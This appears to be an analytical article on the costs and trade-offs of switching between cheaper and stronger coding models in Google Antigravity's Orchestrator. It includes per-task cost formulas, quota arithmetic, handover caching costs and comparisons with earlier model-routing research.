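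GPT-6.2 Sol's advantage is also less certain in coding than in general. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that Sol came within half a point of GPT-6.2 Astra on FrontierCode at about a fifth of the cost. But Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol scored three points lower than GPT-6.1 Sol on the Coding Agent Index, mainly because it left key facts out of its answers about existing code. Several of GPT-6.2 Sol's settings are still on the cost frontier for coding agents. A team choosing between Sol and Hydrogen would do best to run both on its own past bugs and compare the costs.

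### Paying for failures

An agent that fails cheaply still has to try again. If each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, the average number of attempts needed is 1/*p*, so

$$\text{cost per successful task} = \frac{c}{p}.$$

This assumes that someone or something notices every failure and that each new attempt has the same chance as the last.

If Aleinikov's session counts as one attempt, at $0.57 on Hydrogen and $1.52 on Opus 5.5, Hydrogen costs less per completed task as long as it succeeds more than 37.5% as often as Opus 5.5. If Opus 5.5 fixes 80% of a team's bugs, each successful repair costs $1.90, and Hydrogen matches that cost by fixing 30%. If Hydrogen fixes only 25%, each successful repair costs $2.28.

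A programmer's time changes the result much more than the token bill does. If someone must check every attempt, at a cost of *h* each time, the formula becomes

$$\text{cost per successful task} = \frac{c+h}{p}.$$

Five minutes of checking at $60 an hour costs $5, almost nine times the cost of using Hydrogen for the session. The success rates in the table, including the 80% for Opus 5.5, are made up.

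| Hydrogen's success rate | Hydrogen, no checking cost | Opus 5.5, no checking cost | Hydrogen, with checking | Opus 5.5, with checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | $0.73 | $1.90 | $7.14 | $8.15 |
| 60% | $0.95 | $1.90 | $9.28 | $8.15 |
| 25% | $2.28 | $1.90 | $22.28 | $8.15 |

At a 60% success rate, Hydrogen costs half as much as Opus 5.5 if checking is free, and 14% more if each check takes five minutes. The two models cost the same when a check costs $2.28, or a little over two minutes of the programmer's time. With five-minute checks, Hydrogen has to succeed at least 68% of the time to be worth using. Cheap models are therefore more attractive when a test suite does the checking than when a person has to read every change.

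Retries are rarely independent, though. A model that misdiagnoses a bug will often do so again. In the extreme case, Hydrogen would fix six bugs in ten on the first attempt and never fix the other four. If the team gave up on a bug after three attempts, each successful repair would cost $1.71 before any checking, instead of the $0.95 in the table. It makes sense to limit retries and to look at why the first attempt failed before paying for another.

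Unnoticed failures can cost even more. If one accepted repair in ten contained a hidden bug that later took an hour to find and fix, these bugs would cost an average of $6 per accepted repair, over ten times the price of the Hydrogen session. Hydrogen saves $0.95 per session compared with Opus 5.5, so an increase of 1.6 percentage points in the share of repairs with hidden bugs would cancel that saving.

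## Orchestrator: switching between Hydrogen and a stronger model

Orchestrator, Antigravity's option for switching models within a task, pairs Hydrogen with Gemini 4 Carbon. In Google's own test, Orchestrator completed nearly as many tasks as Carbon while using 24% less quota and 19% less time. Searches found no result for Hydrogen alone in the same test, so it is hard to tell how much the switching adds.

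### Why the first prompt is a poor guide

Google's launch post of 12 November, *Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Orchestrator*, argues that running a top reasoning model on every step of a routine job "slows down your loop and burns frontier quota". Much of a coding job is easy work, such as opening files, making edits the agent has already decided on and rerunning tests, but Carbon's tokens cost the same for these steps as for a difficult diagnosis.

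A common remedy is a static router, which estimates a task's difficulty from the first prompt and gives the whole task to the cheapest model that seems good enough. Google objects that the difficult part often appears only after the agent has started.

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to replace an old date library. The request sounds routine, and the first forty files need only mechanical edits. Then a test fails because the old library stored local times and the new one expects universal time, and the agent has to work out what to do with years of customer records. Choosing the model at the start means either leaving that decision to Hydrogen, the weaker model, or paying Carbon's rates for the forty files of mechanical edits. This is less of a problem for a chatbot that answers a single question, because the first prompt contains most of the relevant information.

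Antigravity also has a command called `/swarm`, which Google released in preview with Carbon two days before Orchestrator. It runs several agents at once:

| | Static router | Orchestrator | `/swarm` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of model | Once, from the first prompt | Can change during the task | Not its main purpose |
| How the work proceeds | One model does everything | Two models take turns | A team works in parallel |
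| Best suited to | Short, predictable requests | Everyday features and debugging | Very large jobs that split into parts |
| Main drawback | Can't react to later difficulty | May have to reread the history | Can use up quota quickly |

According to Google's *Swarm (/swarm)*, the named agents in a swarm split up a task, coordinate on a shared message board and have a verifier check their work. In its launch post for Orchestrator, Google describes swarms as suited to jobs that span several worktrees (separate working copies of the same code) and says users launched tens of thousands of swarms in the first couple of days.

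Parallel agents don't always use more tokens than a single agent. Doubleword, which offers an agent swarm, used it to audit 512 source files containing about 2.4 million tokens. The swarm used 5.6 million tokens. The vendor's own projection for a single agent was around 300 million, because it would resend its history on every turn. Splitting the work helps most when agents can check each file separately. It would help less with the date library, where one decision about time zones affects every file.

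### An Orchestrator task from start to finish

*Google Antigravity推Orchestrator 實現AI模型動態切換* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese report on the launch, describes Google's example, in which Carbon investigates the code and plans the work, and Hydrogen then edits and tests the code. If Hydrogen gets stuck, Carbon takes over, examines the problem, corrects the plan and continues.

In the date-library job, Carbon would search the project for every use of the old library and write a plan. Hydrogen would then change the files, install the new package and run the tests. When Hydrogen couldn't fix the time-zone test failure, Carbon would take over again, trace the failure to the stored records and add a conversion step to the plan. Hydrogen could then write the conversion and rerun the tests.

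This is enough to understand the idea but not to predict what Orchestrator will do on a particular job:

| Stage | What Google or press reports describe | What searches did not find |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Carbon can start, by exploring and planning | Whether Hydrogen ever starts |
| First handover | Hydrogen takes over to carry out the plan | The rule that triggers the handover |
| Material passed on | Both models work within one "trajectory" | Whether Hydrogen gets the full history or a summary |
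| Return to Carbon | Hydrogen meets an obstacle | How Orchestrator detects the obstacle |
| Finish | Hydrogen runs the tests | Whether Carbon reviews the finished work |

A trajectory is the running record of an agent's steps. Google's use of the word suggests that Hydrogen has access to Carbon's earlier work, unlike a fresh assistant that receives only a short note. The harness could still shorten the record before passing it on.

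The switch from Hydrogen back to Carbon matters most for reliability. To decide when to switch, Orchestrator might count failed tests, detect repeated edits to the same lines or rely on Hydrogen to request help. Relying on Hydrogen would work badly if it wrongly classified the task as finished. None of these signals would catch an incorrect change that passes every test, so a task could end without Carbon checking it.

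At launch, Orchestrator was available only to Google AI Ultra subscribers, according to 葉, so AI Pro subscribers had to switch models themselves. 葉 also reports that Google plans to support more models and subscription plans.

### Google's test on Terminal-Bench

Rojas reports that Orchestrator achieved "near-Carbon task success rates" on Terminal-Bench 4.0, used 24% less quota and finished tasks 19% faster on average. AlternativeTo attributes the last two figures to Google, and *谷歌Antigravity转向多模型协作* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that they come from Google's own testing. 葉 gives the Terminal-Bench version as 4.1.

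Searches found neither the success rates behind "near-Carbon" nor the number of runs, which matters because the test has only 66 tasks. For an agent that averages 65%, the standard deviation of a single run is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.65 \times 0.35}{66}} \approx 5.9 \text{ percentage points},$$

or about 3.4 points for the average of three runs. A gap of two or three points between Orchestrator and Carbon could therefore be luck in either direction. The thinking levels matter too, since running Carbon at a higher level than Orchestrator's models would make the savings look larger.

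Hydrogen's own score is the most important missing result. The nearest substitute is the 57% on version 4.1 that Rojas attributes to Google. If the two scores are comparable, that is only about eight points, or five tasks, below Carbon's score on version 4.0. Someone might call Orchestrator "near-Carbon" at 63%, which would have recovered most of the difference, but also at 59%, which would have recovered a quarter of it.

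Using Hydrogen alone would probably save far more than 24%. On the Intelligence Index, its cost per task at high is 76% below Carbon's. Dollar costs on one set of tests don't convert directly into quota use on another, but the gap suggests that Orchestrator costs perhaps three times as much as using Hydrogen for everything. The extra cost is easiest to justify when failures are expensive.

Google also made its comparison before Neon came out. Neon can match Carbon's Index score at less than half the cost, so running the whole job on Neon might save more than Orchestrator does, without any handovers. Antigravity's quota may not reflect that difference in cost, and Neon's advantage on the Index may not carry over to Terminal-Bench. Still, Neon is now the more useful baseline for a subscriber choosing from the menu.

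### What the saving means for a subscriber

Antigravity subscribers have a quota that refills after a set period and can run out in the middle of a job. *Two Hours of Carbon* (paddo, 2026) describes a test on the $99.99 AI Ultra plan the day after Carbon's general release. The developer ran four Carbon sessions in parallel at medium, each trying to reproduce a real change to a company's code. The sessions started at 9:04 and ran out of quota at 11:08, when Antigravity reported that it would reset in two hours and five minutes. Thirteen runs had finished, and four stopped partway through.

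Together, those 17 runs took 8.3 hours of agent time and used about $50 of tokens at the API's launch prices. A subscriber who used the whole allowance twice would therefore have received tokens worth roughly the plan's monthly price. The subscription was good value per token, but a subscriber's work could still stop for two hours.

If the 24% saving applied to this kind of work, the same quota would go about 32% further (1 ÷ 0.76 ≈ 1.32), enough for about 22 runs instead of 17. Carbon took 30 minutes per fix on average, and a 19% reduction would bring that to a little over 24. Four parallel sessions would still have used up the quota before lunch.

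paddo also reports that Antigravity's own menu labels `/swarm` "Preview & Quota Heavy". The test didn't use `/swarm`, but four ordinary sessions give some idea of how fast a team of Carbon agents could use up the allowance.

Searches found no formula for converting tokens into quota, so the 24% doesn't directly show how much work Hydrogen did. Suppose that quota follows Google's API prices and that both models need the same tokens for the same work. Hydrogen's rates are 62.5% below Carbon's standard rates, so a 24% saving would mean that Hydrogen handled

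$$\frac{0.24}{0.625} \approx 38\%$$

of the work. At Carbon's introductory rates, which applied when Orchestrator launched, Hydrogen was only 25% cheaper and would have had to handle 96%. The first estimate fits Google's description better, since Carbon would hardly have time to explore and plan in the remaining 4%.

According to 凤凰网, Google removed Gemini 3.8 Flash and Argon from Antigravity on 30 November, after a week's notice in the app, to concentrate computing capacity on newer models such as Neon. It also reset every user's Gemini quota but didn't permanently raise the limits. Version 2.37.0 highlights the remaining quota once it falls to 20% or less, so subscribers get some warning before a long job stops.

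### The cost of switching

A handover can be expensive because the incoming model may have to read the whole history. Providers usually cache the intermediate numbers a model computes while reading a text, but a different model can't normally use them. Searches found no explanation from Google of how Orchestrator handles caches. The figures below are therefore calculated from the published API rates, assuming each model keeps its own cache.

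If Hydrogen takes over a job with a 200,000-token history, reading it afresh costs

$$0.2 \times \$1.50 = \$0.30,$$

where 0.2 is the history in millions of tokens. Reading the same text from Hydrogen's own cache would cost $0.015, so the first turn after the handover costs 28.5 cents extra. For Carbon, at the rates that paddo lists from 1 December, the same history costs $0.80 afresh and $0.04 from cache.

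Hydrogen has to run enough turns after a handover for the savings to cover that cost. Suppose each turn uses 4,000 fresh input tokens and 6,000 output tokens, as in Aleinikov's ten-turn session, and all 10,000 are added to the history. At the handover, a turn with the history cached costs 17.6 cents on Carbon and 6.6 cents on Hydrogen, so each turn moved to Hydrogen saves about 11 cents.

| After Hydrogen takes over | Extra reading cost | Hydrogen turns needed to break even |
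|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen finishes the job | $0.285 | 3 |
| Carbon returns, with the old history still in its cache | $0.285, plus $0.038 per Hydrogen turn | 4 |
| Carbon returns after its cache has expired | $1.045, plus $0.038 per Hydrogen turn | 14 |

The $0.038 is the extra cost, above the cached rate, of having Carbon read the text that Hydrogen added. If the orchestrator returned to Carbon after every two Hydrogen turns, switching would cost more than using Carbon throughout. A long run of edits followed by one return to Carbon should save money, unless Carbon's cache expires during the edits and Hydrogen has taken too few turns for the savings to cover the rereading.

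Carbon's price increase made switching to Hydrogen more worthwhile. At the introductory rates, a turn on Carbon cost 8.8 cents, only 2.2 cents more than on Hydrogen. Switching to Hydrogen would have taken 13 turns to break even, even if the orchestrator never switched back to Carbon.

The harness can reduce the cost by passing Hydrogen a plan instead of the full history. A 5,000-token plan costs Hydrogen less than a cent to read. If Hydrogen then had to reopen 60,000 tokens of files, that would add nine cents, and the total would still be well below the 30 cents for the full history. But the plan may omit something Carbon found while exploring, such as a file that looks unused but isn't. Hydrogen might then repeat Carbon's investigation or make a mistake that Carbon had already ruled out.

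Google's 24% saving presumably accounts for any extra reading, since Google measured quota over whole tasks. But the saving could be smaller in a long session, because the model taking over has more history to reread at each handover.

### Earlier research and similar systems

Research on model routing began with single questions. *FrugalGPT*, a 2023 paper by Chen, Zaharia and Zou at Stanford, sent each question to a sequence of models, starting with a cheap one. A small scoring model judged each answer, and the question went to a more expensive model only if the score was too low. The paper reported matching the best single model on some tasks at up to 98% lower cost. *RouteLLM*, by Ong and colleagues in 2024, chose between a strong and a weak model before either had answered. Its router learned from people's preferences between chatbot answers, and in some cases it cut costs by more than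 half without reducing quality.

Both methods suit work where each question is independent of the others. An agent's later steps depend on its earlier ones, so a poor choice on step 5 can ruin step 50. When the agent switches models, the new model may also have to process the history again.

*AOrchestra* (2026) is closer to what Google built because it makes a new choice at each step. A central model creates a specialist agent for the next piece of work and selects its tools, its model and the part of the history it needs. With a Gemini 3 model, the system improved on the strongest alternative by a relative 16.28% across three benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench and the coding test SWE-Bench. That would raise a 50% success rate to about 58%. The design changes the context and tools as well as the model, so the gain can't all be credited to model choice.

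Two vendors' tests on Terminal-Bench 2.0, an older and easier version, show how much results can vary. Blackbox AI's *Orchestrator–Executor* reports that the score rose from 58.4 with a single model to 69.7 when a strong model explored and planned while a cheaper one wrote the code. The company says the pair did better because a model working alone tends to settle on a plausible approach and miss a procedure that the task requires. But if the single model was the cheaper one, some of the gain would come simply from adding a better model.

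The coding-tool company Kilo got a much larger saving and a much lower score from its automatic model choice, Auto Efficient. It ran 89 tasks five times each and compared the result with Claude Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model:

| | Auto Efficient | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts solved | 208 of 445 (46.7%) | 301 of 445 (67.6%) |
| Cost per attempt at a task | $0.22 | $0.97 |
| Cost per solved task | $0.47 | $1.43 |

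Opus succeeded on 93 more attempts than Auto Efficient for about $328 more, or roughly $3.50 per additional success. That is a good price if a failure takes up even five minutes of a programmer's time. Google reports a smaller saving for Orchestrator, with apparently a much smaller loss of quality. Customers can calculate the price of each additional success for Auto Efficient because Kilo published both success rates, but they can't do so for Orchestrator from the available figures.

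Handovers can also cause failures that a single model avoids. Quesma published a developer's account of building an orchestrator that delegated parts of benchmark tasks to other models. One model refused a subtask that amounted to finding a secret. The developer's unproven explanation is that the request looked suspicious without its original context. The single agents on the leaderboard did not encounter that refusal.

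The same developer let the orchestrator decide whether to call a verifier, and it called one on 76% of runs. Verification was the strongest predictor of a run's success, and the developer attributes a loss of 48 points to making it optional. Some of the difference may have another cause, because a run that is going badly may never reach verification. Even so, the result is a good reason for anyone building such a system to make the final check compulsory, and for Google to state whether Orchestrator does so.

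### Who controls the choice

In his account of the launch, Smith warns that development teams need to consider who controls routing, not just price and benchmark scores. Searches found no published rule for Orchestrator's handovers and no indication of whether Antigravity labels each change with the model that wrote it. A team that wanted to review Hydrogen's edits more closely than Carbon's might not be able to tell them apart. Bad results would also be harder to investigate, because the same request could follow a different route the next time.

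Google's incentives don't fully match its subscribers'. Under a fixed monthly price, Google saves computing capacity whenever Hydrogen does work that Carbon would otherwise have done. Subscribers' quota also lasts longer, but they get worse results if Hydrogen is given a task it can't handle. Google could also change how much work each model gets without changing the name in the menu. There is no evidence that it has done so, and a team could check by rerunning a fixed set of its past bugs every few weeks.

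Searches found no direct reply from Google to this concern, but Antigravity offers alternatives. Orchestrator is optional, and the menu still lists Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon separately, along with two Claude models. The label "Orchestrator (Carbon)" at least identifies the stronger model. Developers can also use Antigravity's software development kit to assign models by hand in a multi-agent workflow, as 葉 notes. For example, they could have Carbon write every plan, take over after two failed repairs by Hydrogen, and review the final changes. That takes more work than choosing a menu option, but it leaves a record of which model did what.
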